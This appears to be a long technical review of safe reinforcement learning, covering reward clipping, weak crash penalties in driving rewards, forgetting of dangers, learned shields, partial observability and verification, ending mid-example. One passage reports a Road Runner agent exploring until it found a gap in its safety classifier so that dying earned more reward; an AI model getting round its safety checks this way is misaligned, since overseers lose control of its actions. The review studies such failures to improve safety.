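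Reward clipping can make a penalty of any size too small to deter the unsafe choice. Some training programs replace every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1 to keep learning stable. If the agent receives the shortcut's gain of 2 in a single step, clipping reduces it to 1, and it also reduces a crash penalty of 1,000 to 1. The crash penalty then averages 0.01 per trip against a gain of 1, and the designers can't fix this by setting a larger penalty. Dividing all rewards by the same constant would preserve their relative sizes, although the ordinary rewards might become very small.

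The theorem also assumes that the agent can assign each state its own exact value. A neural network cannot do this, because an update for one state changes its estimates for similar ones. A huge penalty for falling off a ledge can therefore lower the estimates for safe positions nearby, and points earned in safe positions can raise the estimate for the ledge above its true value. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety in this case. They note that penalties often work well in practice, citing a 2019 OpenAI benchmark in which penalty methods kept within the safety limits while doing useful work and outperformed some algorithms designed for cost limits.

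### What published driving rewards tolerate

Many researchers have not penalised car crashes heavily, although this is an obvious thing to do. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten in detail, often asking the researchers for missing information, and could calculate returns for nine.

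They first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher score. The table shows four of the nine rewards, with the team's estimates of the total reward for each outcome.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
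| Town driving in CARLA, a driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Highway driving with a bonus for overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving with rewards between −1 and 1 per step | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the CARLA task, the car earned 1 point for each metre of progress and lost 0.00002 points for the maximum amount of collision damage. The penalty for destroying the car therefore equalled the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress, though the car could also lose up to 2 points for leaving its lane. In the third task, the car lost 1 point for a crash, which it could earn back in a tenth of a second by driving at the right speed.

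Only the intersection reward and one for driving among pedestrians scored the parked car above the crash. For these two, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would score the same. If a fraction p of trips succeeds and the rest end in a crash halfway, that point is where

p × (return for success) + (1 − p) × (return for a crash) = return for staying parked

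For the intersection, p is about 83%, so driving would score better than staying parked even if the car crashed on nearly one crossing in six, or once every 0.11 km. Under the other reward, driving would score better only if the car crashed on fewer than about one trip in 26, or less than once every 1.02 km.

The team compared these figures with an estimated crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most. They made the estimate by multiplying that group's crash rate by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers. The team says one of the nine, which came from a racing video game, should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

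These figures compare bad driving with not driving, but a trained agent may also be able to drive well, so it would not necessarily crash that often. In every row of the table, completing the trip scores more than crashing. At the intersection, the gap comes almost entirely from the 10-point collision penalty. In the other three rows, it is mostly the reward the car would have earned on the rest of the trip. Because a crash ends the episode, the car loses that reward even when the collision penalty is tiny. If the agent can drive carefully without losing reward, doing so is the best policy under all four rewards.

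The reward can favor unsafe driving when careful driving is slower. At the intersection, the car loses 0.05 points per second, and a crash leaves it 10.9 points worse off than a successful crossing. If we ignore discounting, as Knox and colleagues do, saving one second makes up for an extra crash risk of up to 0.05/10.9, or about 0.46%. The best policy could therefore cross one second faster even if that caused about one extra crash in every 220 crossings. This is the same tradeoff as in the shortcut example, with g = 0.05 and C = 10.9.

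At least 13 of the 19 papers also used reward shaping, which adds hints such as bonuses for overtaking or penalties for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The team studied eight of the 13 papers in detail, and none of those eight separated its hints from its real objective or discussed whether the hints changed the best policy.

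The rewards date from 2017 to 2020 and come from research simulations, so they are not evidence about cars now on the road. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. That method favours low crash penalties, because with a realistic penalty, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the agent's driving improves.

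## When learning forgets the danger or exploration goes on

Some trained agents return to unsafe states even though the reward clearly favours avoiding them. A neural network that is still learning can lose what it learned earlier about a danger. An agent that still takes random actions can also enter an unsafe state by chance, even one it has learned to avoid.

### How an agent forgets a danger

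Suppose a DQN agent has to learn to stay away from a ledge. It stores its experiences in a replay buffer, a memory of fixed size where new steps push out the oldest ones, and trains on small random batches from this buffer. Forgetting can then happen as follows:

1. The agent falls off the ledge a few times. Training on these falls lowers its estimate for stepping forward there.
2. It stops going near the ledge, so its new experiences contain no falls.
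3. The old falls become a smaller and smaller share of the buffer and eventually drop out.
4. Training keeps adjusting the network's weights to fit experiences from other places. The estimate for the ledge depends on the same weights, so it drifts.
5. If it drifts high enough, stepping forward becomes the top-rated action, and the agent falls again.

The new fall puts the danger back into the buffer, and the cycle can start over.

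If the buffer holds a million steps, 100 of them falls, and each batch contains 32 steps, only about one batch in 300 includes a fall. After a million more steps without falls, no batch does. The size of the penalty then makes no difference, because an experience that has left the buffer can't influence the network. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) make this argument, first published in 2016, in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They add that keeping every experience would not solve the problem, since the share of falls in the data would still shrink towards zero.

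A lookup table does not forget in this way, because each update changes only the entry for the step being updated. The entry for stepping off the ledge keeps its low value for as long as the agent stays away. In a neural network, training on a batch also changes the outputs for states outside that batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls this side effect "churn" and notes that most deep reinforcement learning methods neglect it.

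### Punished but not blocked

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a large penalty could make an agent reliably safe. They used three Atari games and declared one outcome unsafe in each:

- **Pong:** the paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game.
- **Space Invaders:** the agent shoots its own defensive barriers.
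- **Road Runner:** the agent loses a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it.

For the first 4.5 hours of training, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose an unsafe action, the human replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. An image classifier trained to imitate these decisions then took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The classifier was, in effect, a shield learned from human examples instead of computed from a model of the environment.

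The comparison agent also started under human control. After that, it still received the penalty for each violation, but nothing blocked its actions. In Pong, the penalty was 46 points larger than the best return any agent had achieved without oversight, so an agent could never gain overall from a violation. The margin in Road Runner was 15,000 points. Space Invaders is weaker evidence because reward clipping kept the penalty from outweighing all the other reward the agent might get.

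Agents with neither a penalty nor a shield committed more than 10,000 violations in each of the three games. The penalty reduced this number considerably, but the violation rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any game. In Pong it seemed to level off at a low value.

To find out why, the team counted how often the shielded Pong agent attempted a violation after it had mastered the game. The agent used A3C, which adjusts the policy directly from its latest experience, here every 20 steps. The researchers switched learning and random action choice on and off separately. The table shows attempted violations per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

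| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the top-rated action | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

With learning still on, removing random choices raised the violation rate more than sixfold, which suggests that those choices had not caused the violations. The rate fell only when the researchers switched learning off, and it reached zero when they also removed the randomness. Long after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability that its policy gave to an unsafe action still swung between one in a billion and 0.3.

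Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent was forgetting. The sixfold rise fits this explanation, although they do not discuss it. When the agent has come to rank an unsafe action highest, removing randomness makes it take that action more often.

The experiment covers one game and one algorithm, and it counts attempts by an agent that may have come to rely on its shield. But the unblocked agent, which trained mostly without a shield, also kept committing violations.

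Attempted violations quickly became rare in the training data, falling from about one observation in 166 early in training to roughly one in 100,000 after 200,000 frames. At that rate, an agent that learns from 20 steps at a time would encounter a violation in only one update out of 5,000.

This rarity also makes the classifier slow to train. It needed about 120 examples of attempted violations in Pong, and the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, so collecting the examples took around four hours. With an agent that was already careful, it would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where many ledges are far from the start, the researchers estimate it would take at least a year.

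### How the Road Runner agent got past its shield

The classifier blocked every violation in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Pong it worked even on an agent that had previously received rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The classifier had no cycle of forgetting, because its training ended before it took over.

The first classifier for Road Runner failed. An agent can earn more by dying at exactly the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level instead of playing the harder second level. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The classifier's training images probably included few like this, and it did not block these deaths. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent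 with no oversight.

The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier. The average death rate then fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. It was 0.005 without oversight, so the improved shield prevented about 98% of deaths.

These deaths occurred because the reward favoured dying and the agent kept exploring until it found a gap in the shield, not because the agent forgot the danger. A fixed shield can still fail when the agent reaches situations its designers did not cover.

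### A second network that remembers

Lipton and colleagues designed a simple task called Adventure Seeker to show forgetting. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. On each turn it moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to its position. If it goes past either end of the hill, it falls off and the episode ends.

The reward gives the player no reason to fall. If it started in the middle and always moved right, it would fall after about 50 turns with about 38 points. If it stayed near position 0.9 instead, it would earn about 0.9 points every turn for as long as it survived.

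A DQN agent quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed to always moving right. Moving right does increase the reward in most of the places the agent visits, so a network that has forgotten the falls can easily apply the same pattern at the edge, where the agent falls. The same algorithm also kept failing at a constant rate on Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, even though a perfect policy would never drop the pole.

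These experiments show that a DQN forgets. Neither task had a separate penalty for failure, so the Pong experiment is better evidence that a large penalty does not prevent forgetting.

Lipton and colleagues propose a remedy called intrinsic fear, which adds a second network, the fear model. This network estimates the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a violation within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each violation, the method puts the last few states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. The fear model always trains on equal numbers of states from each buffer, so dangerous states make up half its training data no matter how rare violations become.

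An ordinary DQN moves its estimate for each step towards the reward plus the value of the best next action. With discounting left out, intrinsic fear changes this target to

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated return for taking action a′ there, and λ sets the strength of the fear penalty. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so a state with a 50% chance of leading to a fall took 20 points from the agent, while a turn could earn at most about 1. An agent that drifts back towards the edge receives this penalty before it falls, even if its replay buffer no longer contains any falls.

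All the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs of Adventure Seeker. In Cart-Pole, a radius of five steps worked on some runs and failed on others, because the agent could no longer recover five steps before a fall. A radius of 20 steps worked better.

The researchers also tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a violation. In Asteroids, the fear model increased reward and reduced violations. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, it enabled the agent to learn the task, while the ordinary DQN earned no reward in the time available. In Seaquest, it increased reward but left the violation rate about the same. Remembering danger is evidently not enough to reduce violations when losing a life can lead to more points.

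Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the method can reduce reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger states for at most a fraction ε of the time, then a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ at 40 and ε at 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. The limit applies to the best policy for the changed reward, so it does not guarantee that a network will learn that policy or keep it.

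Later work has kept the idea but changed the source of the fear. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) taught an agent to fear danger by showing it a few examples, so that it did not have to die first. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines a limit on average fear with a penalty large enough to rank every unsafe trajectory below every safe one.

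### What research since 2025 adds

In a parking experiment, forgetting closely followed the contents of the replay buffer. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated cars to park in spaces at four different angles, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, lost its skill at perpendicular parking soon after the angle first changed. SAC, which had a buffer of a million steps, kept the skill until around step 1.25 million, when only about a quarter of its buffer came from perpendicular parking.

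When the researchers mixed all four angles throughout training, the agents learned each one about as well as when they trained on it alone. The networks therefore had enough capacity for all four skills, and the order of the data caused the forgetting.

The team also tried elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Without it, PPO's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 90 percentage points by the end of training. With the method's best settings, the success rate still fell by 76 points.

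In that experiment, the researchers changed the task, but a policy also changes its own training data as it improves. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tested whether this alone causes forgetting. They collected successful answers from language models during reinforcement learning on a fixed set of logic, mathematics and programming problems. They then trained fresh copies of the models on these answers, either in their original order or shuffled.

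Training in the original order caused more forgetting than shuffled training in all six combinations of model and subject. In one programming test, the models ended an average of 12.4 percentage points below their earlier best on each problem, compared with 4.3 points after shuffled training. Mixing old successes back into the training data reduced the loss in all six cases. The experiment measures lost skills, not safety violations, but it isolates the same process that sends an agent back to the ledge, in which better behaviour removes old experiences from the data.

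Researchers can't simply aim to eliminate forgetting. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that an ideal learner using exact Bayesian updates, which combine old and new evidence by the rules of probability, does not forget by their definition. Ordinary neural networks do forget, even when the source of the data doesn't change. In the paper's regression tasks, networks learned most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting, because retaining everything made it harder to absorb new information.

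An agent that remembers how to do a task may still forget how to do it safely. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on a series of tasks, such as turning a tap and pressing a button. They used constrained policy optimisation, which sets a limit on penalties for unsafe behaviour during training. In every task, the arm had to avoid tipping over a nearby coffee mug. Violations still jumped when it switched to the button task, and again when it returned to that task later.

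The same team combined elastic weight consolidation with a penalty for unsafe behaviour. This avoided the jumps and reduced total cost by almost two thirds compared with the cost-limit agent, but the arm completed only 14% of its tasks, down from 85%. Weight consolidation without the penalty gave a high success rate but the highest cost of any method tested.

Even when unsafe states are still in the data, a network may underestimate their cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace this to choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. The team found such underestimates in two widely used cost-limit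 methods. Their own method stores unsafe states and adds a cost to similar ones, which considerably reduced violations during training.

Replaying bad experiences more often has had mixed results. Lipton and colleagues saw no improvement over an ordinary DQN. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, had more success with simulated agents that had to cross an arena without being caught by a robot predator. Filling half of each training batch with bad experiences gave the best early performance. For longer training, they mainly relied on multiplying the penalties in those experiences by 200, which led the agents to take more cautious routes along the walls. That change raises the penalty for danger as well as helping the agent remember it, so better memory may not explain the added caution.

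### Falling off a cliff the agent knows about

Exploration can cause violations even if the agent forgets nothing. The standard illustration is the cliff walking task from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, where the agent uses a lookup table. *Numerical Computing with Python*, a programming handbook, implements it on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells in between are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. It picks a direction at random on 10% of its moves.

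The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. A path along the top row takes 17. Two similar algorithms learn different paths because they judge the next state differently. With no discounting, they move their estimates towards these targets:

- **Q-learning:** r + max Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the best next action.
- **SARSA:** r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random.

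In a cell on the cliff's edge, six steps from the goal, the best action is worth −6. Moving up or left wastes two steps and is worth −8. Stepping off the cliff is worth −113, which is the 100-point penalty plus another 13 steps from the start. Q-learning counts only the best action, so it values the cell at −6. SARSA averages over the actions the agent actually takes, which are the best action 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. Even if the agent never slipped again after this move, the average would be about −8.8. This is why cells on the edge get lower values under SARSA, according to lecture slides from Tufts University.

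Q-learning therefore learns the path along the edge and sometimes falls off while exploring. SARSA learns a longer path further up the grid and earns more reward during training, although Q-learning's policy is the best one for an agent that never makes a random move.

A rough calculation shows why the agent scores better by taking the detour. At each of the ten cells along the edge, it has a 2.5% chance of randomly stepping into the cliff, so it falls on about 22% of crossings. It loses an average of 2.5 points per cell, or 25 points for the whole edge, while even the longest detour adds only four steps.

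SARSA avoids the edge only because the agent sometimes moves at random. If the designers gradually reduce these random moves to zero during training, SARSA also ends up on the path along the edge. That path is then safe, because this grid has no wind.

### What freezing a policy cures

Freezing the weights keeps the agent from forgetting the danger, and always taking the top-rated action prevents unsafe random moves. In Pong, doing both reduced attempted violations from about one episode in 80 to none. In cliff walking, the Q-learning agent falls on roughly a fifth of its crossings, but it stops falling when random moves are switched off, with no further training.

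A frozen policy keeps any flaws it had when the designers froze it. The Pong agent temporarily gave an unsafe action a 30% probability. Later training corrected this lapse, but freezing the network at that point would have made it permanent. Designers can save several versions during training and test each one, but this helps only if the tests reach the situations that the network has forgotten.

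Freezing the policy also fails to remove the risks in its learned behaviour, such as a drone's short route past a building. Agents in the crossroads and gravity tasks were still frequently unsafe with both exploration and learning switched off.

A frozen agent also cannot adapt if its surroundings change or a part breaks. Designers may then have to resume training, and the agent can forget the old danger again. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) demonstrates such forgetting with a two-state example. The agent starts out behaving well in one state, but further training begins mostly in the other, and what it learns there overwrites the good behaviour.

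## When the agent cannot tell which state it is in

If two states look identical but require different actions, an agent that acts only on its current observation will treat them the same way, however long it trains. Remembering earlier observations may help it tell the states apart, but then it has to learn to infer its state from those memories as well as how to act.

### Beliefs and belief supports

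The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of possible observations and a function O(z|s) that gives the probability of observing z in state s. The agent receives the observation but not the state. In the Obstacle maze, for example, all cells without a trap or exit look the same.

An agent that knows all the probabilities can use Bayes' rule to calculate a belief, which assigns a probability to every state given the history so far. The belief support is the set of states whose probability is above zero. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, give a rule for updating a belief support B after action a and observation z:

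B′ = {s′ : P(s′|s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z|s′) > 0}

The new set contains every state that the agent could have reached from a state in the old set and that could have produced the new observation. To apply the rule, the agent needs to know which moves and observations are possible, but not how likely they are.

The small grid below follows rules like those of Obstacle. Each move takes the agent one cell, or two with 10% probability. The agent stops at the edge of the grid, and passing over a cell has no effect. It can detect only traps and exits. It starts in 1B or 1C with equal probability.

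| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | possible start | | | |
| **B** | possible start | | trap | |
| **A** | | | | exit |

Suppose the agent goes east. From 1B it could land in 2B or 3B, and from 1C in 2C or 3C. It observes no trap, which rules out 3B, so the belief support is now {2B, 2C, 3C}.

The agent then moves south. From 2B it reaches 2A, and from 2C it reaches 2B or 2A. From 3C it lands in the trap at 3B, unless it moves two cells to 3A. If it observes no trap, the new belief support is {2A, 2B, 3A}.

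The belief also assigns a probability to each possible state. After the move east, the agent has about a 47% chance of being in 2B, the same chance of being in 2C, and about a 5% chance of being in 3C. Going south therefore carries a risk of just under 5%. The belief support omits these probabilities, so 3C counts as much as the two likelier cells, and a shield that works from the belief support would block the move south.

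The agent could have avoided all risk by going north first. It would have ended up in 1C from either start, and would then have known where it was. From there it could have made three moves east along the top row to column 4 and gone safely down to the exit. In Evade, another of the six tasks, the agent has a special action that resolves uncertainty by scanning the whole grid. In one example from Carr and colleagues, the shield blocked the moves south and east, and the agent scanned instead.

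### Why the agent in Obstacle went south

Carr and colleagues describe a collision in Obstacle in detail. After two steps, an unshielded DQN agent could have been in any of several cells, spread over two columns. It estimated the return of each action as follows:

| Possible positions | West | South | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both columns | 733 | 784 | 606 | 687 |
| Second column only | 499 | −456 | −417 | 404 |

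South had the highest estimate, so the agent went south. It went south again on the next step, hit a trap and lost 1,000 points. Going south was good from anywhere in the first column but dangerous from the second. The bottom row of the table shows that the agent had learned something about this danger, since it rated south worst when only the second column was possible.

The top row is what averaging would produce. If b(s) is the probability of being in state s, the expected return of action a is

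Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking that action in that state. DQN approximates this average without calculating any beliefs. The agent meets the same input many times, sometimes with a good outcome and sometimes with a bad one, and each update pulls its estimate towards the latest outcome. Nine outcomes worth 922 and one worth −456, for example, average 784.

Those numbers correspond to a 10% chance of being in the second column. On the same assumption, west would be worth about 759 from the first column. South would then be better than west by 163 points in the first column and worse by 955 in the second, an average advantage of 51. West would be the better choice only if the agent's estimated chance of being in the second column were above about 15%. This is only an illustration, because Carr and colleagues do not report the probabilities and the network's estimates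 were rough.

An agent can therefore take a serious risk even though it has learned that the action is bad in one of the positions it might be in. The calculation is the same as for the risky shortcut, except that the risk comes from the agent not knowing where it is rather than from the wind.

But this agent probably did not have to take risks just because it could not tell which state it was in. Carr and colleagues also tested a shielded agent that chose at random among the allowed actions. It reached the exit in an average of 47 steps, which is worth about 950 points after losing 1 point per step. The unshielded agent's highest estimate was 784. Unless its first two moves had already taken it out of the safe region, the unshielded agent could have earned more without any risk by using the belief support well. Carr and colleagues conclude that DQN did not account well for the uncertainty.

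### Giving the agent more information

Three further tests help to separate a lack of information from a failure to use it.

In one experiment, Carr and colleagues let the agent observe its exact state. REINFORCE then quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. The rewards and the algorithm were unchanged, so neither was enough to prevent good behaviour on its own. This is the strongest evidence that partial observability caused much of the trouble in these tasks. However, full observability makes a task easier both by removing the need to act under uncertainty and by giving the agent's network a much simpler pattern to learn.

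Another test kept the uncertainty but added a state estimator, which gives the agent its belief support as an extra input so that it doesn't have to work out its possible positions from memory. In Obstacle, even a shielded agent needed roughly 2,000 episodes to learn the task from plain observations, while one with the state estimator learned it quickly. The estimator also sped up learning in Avoid. Overall, it helped less than a shield.

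A state estimator summarises the past, but to avoid a trap, the agent must also predict what each action will do. Carr and colleagues give the example of switching on a light, which is useful and safe unless there is a gas leak. The agent can use an estimator to infer that a leak is possible, but it still has to learn that the switch is then dangerous, and without a shield it may have to learn this by causing an explosion.

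In the last test, run in Obstacle, an unshielded agent received the observation, the belief support and the list of actions that a shield would have allowed. It could have stayed safe by always choosing from the list, but it still earned far less reward than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

The unshielded agent had all the information it needed, so the remaining gap must come from learning. The network received the list as extra input numbers, with nothing to indicate what they meant, so the agent had to learn by trial and error that actions missing from the list could lead to a trap. This is hard early in training because an unshielded agent that moves at random in Obstacle crashes after about 12 steps on average and gets a very low reward 95% of the time.

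The shielded agent, by contrast, had little left to learn. Its plain observation was the same in every ordinary cell, but its allowed actions changed with the belief support, so the shield supplied the memory that the policy lacked. Even random choices among those actions earned about 950 points, so the comparison reflects the shield's effect more than how well either agent learned.

Carr and colleagues measured reward in all three tests but give no violation counts for them. The 1,023 violations after training come from the main experiment, so we don't know how far that number would have fallen with full observability. A few violations could remain without visibly changing the reward curve, because the team rescaled rewards to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them over the six tasks. If an agent hit a trap in 1% of Obstacle episodes and was otherwise perfect, the average would fall by less than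 0.002.

Small networks and short training may also explain part of the gap. The REINFORCE and DQN networks each had a single hidden layer of 100 units, and the appendix lists the DQN's activation function as "None". If that applies to the hidden layer, the network could only add up a separate contribution from each input. It could learn that a cell makes south less attractive, but not that the cell matters more in combination with others. A larger network with more training might have learned to use the list of allowed actions. The tests therefore show that these agents failed to turn information into safe behaviour, but not that every unshielded agent must fail.

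### Memory helps only if the agent has a reason to be safe

*Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compared the reward earned by agents with and without memory of past observations in simulated drug dosing. Memory made little difference when the agents could observe the patient's full state, but gave a large advantage when measurements were missing or noisy. This shows that memory can compensate for missing information, but not that it prevents violations.

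*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) measured safety directly and found that memory alone was not enough. The study used a grid of 49 cells in which the agent received one of only five observations: safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal. One observation in ten was random. The agent earned reward only at the goal, and each step in an unsafe cell added 1 to a separate cost, with later steps counting for less.

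The researchers trained agents with and without a limit of 0.692 on the expected cost and varied how many past steps the agents could remember. The table shows how far the average cost exceeded the limit.

| Past steps remembered | Excess cost, trained with the limit | Excess cost, trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.682 | 1.158 |
| 1 | 0.541 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.331 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 0.299 | 1.504 |
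| 4 | 0.237 | 0.922 |

Every additional step of memory made the agent safer when the limit was in place. Without the limit, safety did not improve steadily, and the agent that remembered three steps was less safe than the one with no memory. This makes sense because the reward did not penalise unsafe cells, so better knowledge of its position helped an agent without the limit reach the goal, whether or not the route was safe.

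These figures average over all 10,000 policies produced during training, so early mistakes count as much as later ones, and the final policies may have been safer. Zaccaria and colleagues also used planning software to approximate the best policies directly from a model of the grid, which largely removes learning problems from the comparison. With partial observations and the limit, the best policy they found earned a reward of 3.43 at a cost of 0.68. Without the limit, it earned 3.90 at a cost of 1.30. With full observability and the limit, the best policy earned 4.16 at a cost of 0.69. On this grid, an agent with partial observations could still stay within the limit, but it earned less reward than a fully informed agent under the same limit. The policy planned with partial observations was also more cautious than the fully informed one and tended to head for the edge of the grid when it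 was in certain unsafe cells.

Better training can also make an agent safer without giving it more information during use. In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on simulated robot tasks. Each agent had a world model, a network that summarises past observations and predicts what will happen next. During training, the parts of the system that estimated future reward and safety violations received the simulator's true state. The finished agent had only partial observations, yet it was safer and earned more reward than agents trained with existing safe reinforcement learning methods. Some of the harm that seems to come from missing information during use may therefore come from the difficulty of learning without that information.

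Huang and colleagues also offer the theoretical explanation that agents with partial observations tend to underestimate future risk. The proof is less convincing than the experiments. It compares the highest values achievable with and without the true state, then applies the result to costs, which an agent should minimize. For a fixed policy, averaging the expected cost over the possible states gives an unbiased estimate.

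An agent may not need a complete belief about its state to act safely. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller that doses insulin for simulated patients without information about their meals. The controller summarises recent measurements and doses, predicts the near-term risk of each possible dose, and rules out doses above a risk threshold. Blood glucose stayed in the target range 82% of the time for adults and 72% for adolescents. Both results were better than those of a planner that tracked beliefs, and the controller needed about a tenth of the computing time. In adolescents, however, the planner let glucose fall too low less often, though it let glucose rise too high much more often. Because the controller removes risky doses before choosing one, it works much like a shield with learned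 risk estimates, so its results are not evidence that a policy with memory is safe by itself.

Belief supports also become less useful when sensors make mistakes. In the grid with random observations, every cell can produce all five observations, so no observation rules out a cell. Moving doesn't help either, because any move can go in any of the four directions. The belief support therefore never shrinks, and within a few moves it includes every cell. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found that shields based on belief supports can become too cautious to be usable because they ignore how likely each sensor error is. They instead estimate a range for the probability of each error and block actions that are too risky under any belief consistent with those ranges. A related shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception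 Agents* (2025) made a simulated taxiing aircraft safer, but sometimes left it with no permitted action.

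## Unsafe behaviour that ordinary testing misses

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by running the agent. But an agent can finish a test without a violation even though it would choose an unsafe action in some situations. More trials may reveal some of these situations. Analysing the policy's network directly can reveal others, including ones that would rarely come up in a trial.

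### What a clean test is worth

Suppose an agent has the same unknown probability p of a violation in every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through n trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The paper gives the rule for n above 30, so the first row of the table uses the exact equation.

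| Trials without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the violation rate, not an estimate of it. An agent with 100 clean trials may be safe, or it may crash on 2% of trips and have avoided a crash by chance. Ruling out more than one violation in a million uses takes about 3 million clean trials, which would take a single robot nearly six years at one minute per trial. Simulated trials are faster, but their results apply to the simulator and may not hold for the real robot.

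The trials also have to resemble the agent's later use. A thousand trips without a crash through the same five rooms don't establish a limit on how often the agent would crash in a sixth. Picking the best agents from a large batch weakens the evidence too. If 250 agents each crashed on 3% of trips, about 12 of them would still complete 100 trips without a crash and would appear safer than the others, despite having the same crash rate.

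### How a solver checks a policy

Formal verification checks the trained network mathematically instead of running trials. Researchers write down a property, such as "never go forward with an obstacle ahead", and a program called a solver searches for an input that makes the network violate it. The solver finds such an input, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

To check a safety property, researchers have to express it in numbers. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) gives an example for a robot with five distance sensors. The front sensor reads at most 0.05, its two neighbours read between 0.03 and 0.08, the outer two read at least 0.95, and the target can be anywhere. For every such input, the network must give "forward" a lower score than either turn.

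A made-up network with two inputs shows how the search works. Let d be the distance to the obstacle ahead and t the distance to the target, both between 0 and 1. The robot goes forward if this number is positive, and turns otherwise:

4 × max(0, d − 0.1) + 2 × max(0, t − 0.8) − 0.3

Each max(0, …) is a ReLU, a common network unit that outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive ones unchanged. The property is that the robot never goes forward when d is at most 0.05. In that range the first ReLU outputs zero, so the solver has only two cases to check:

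- If t is at most 0.8, the second ReLU also outputs zero. The total is −0.3, and the robot turns.
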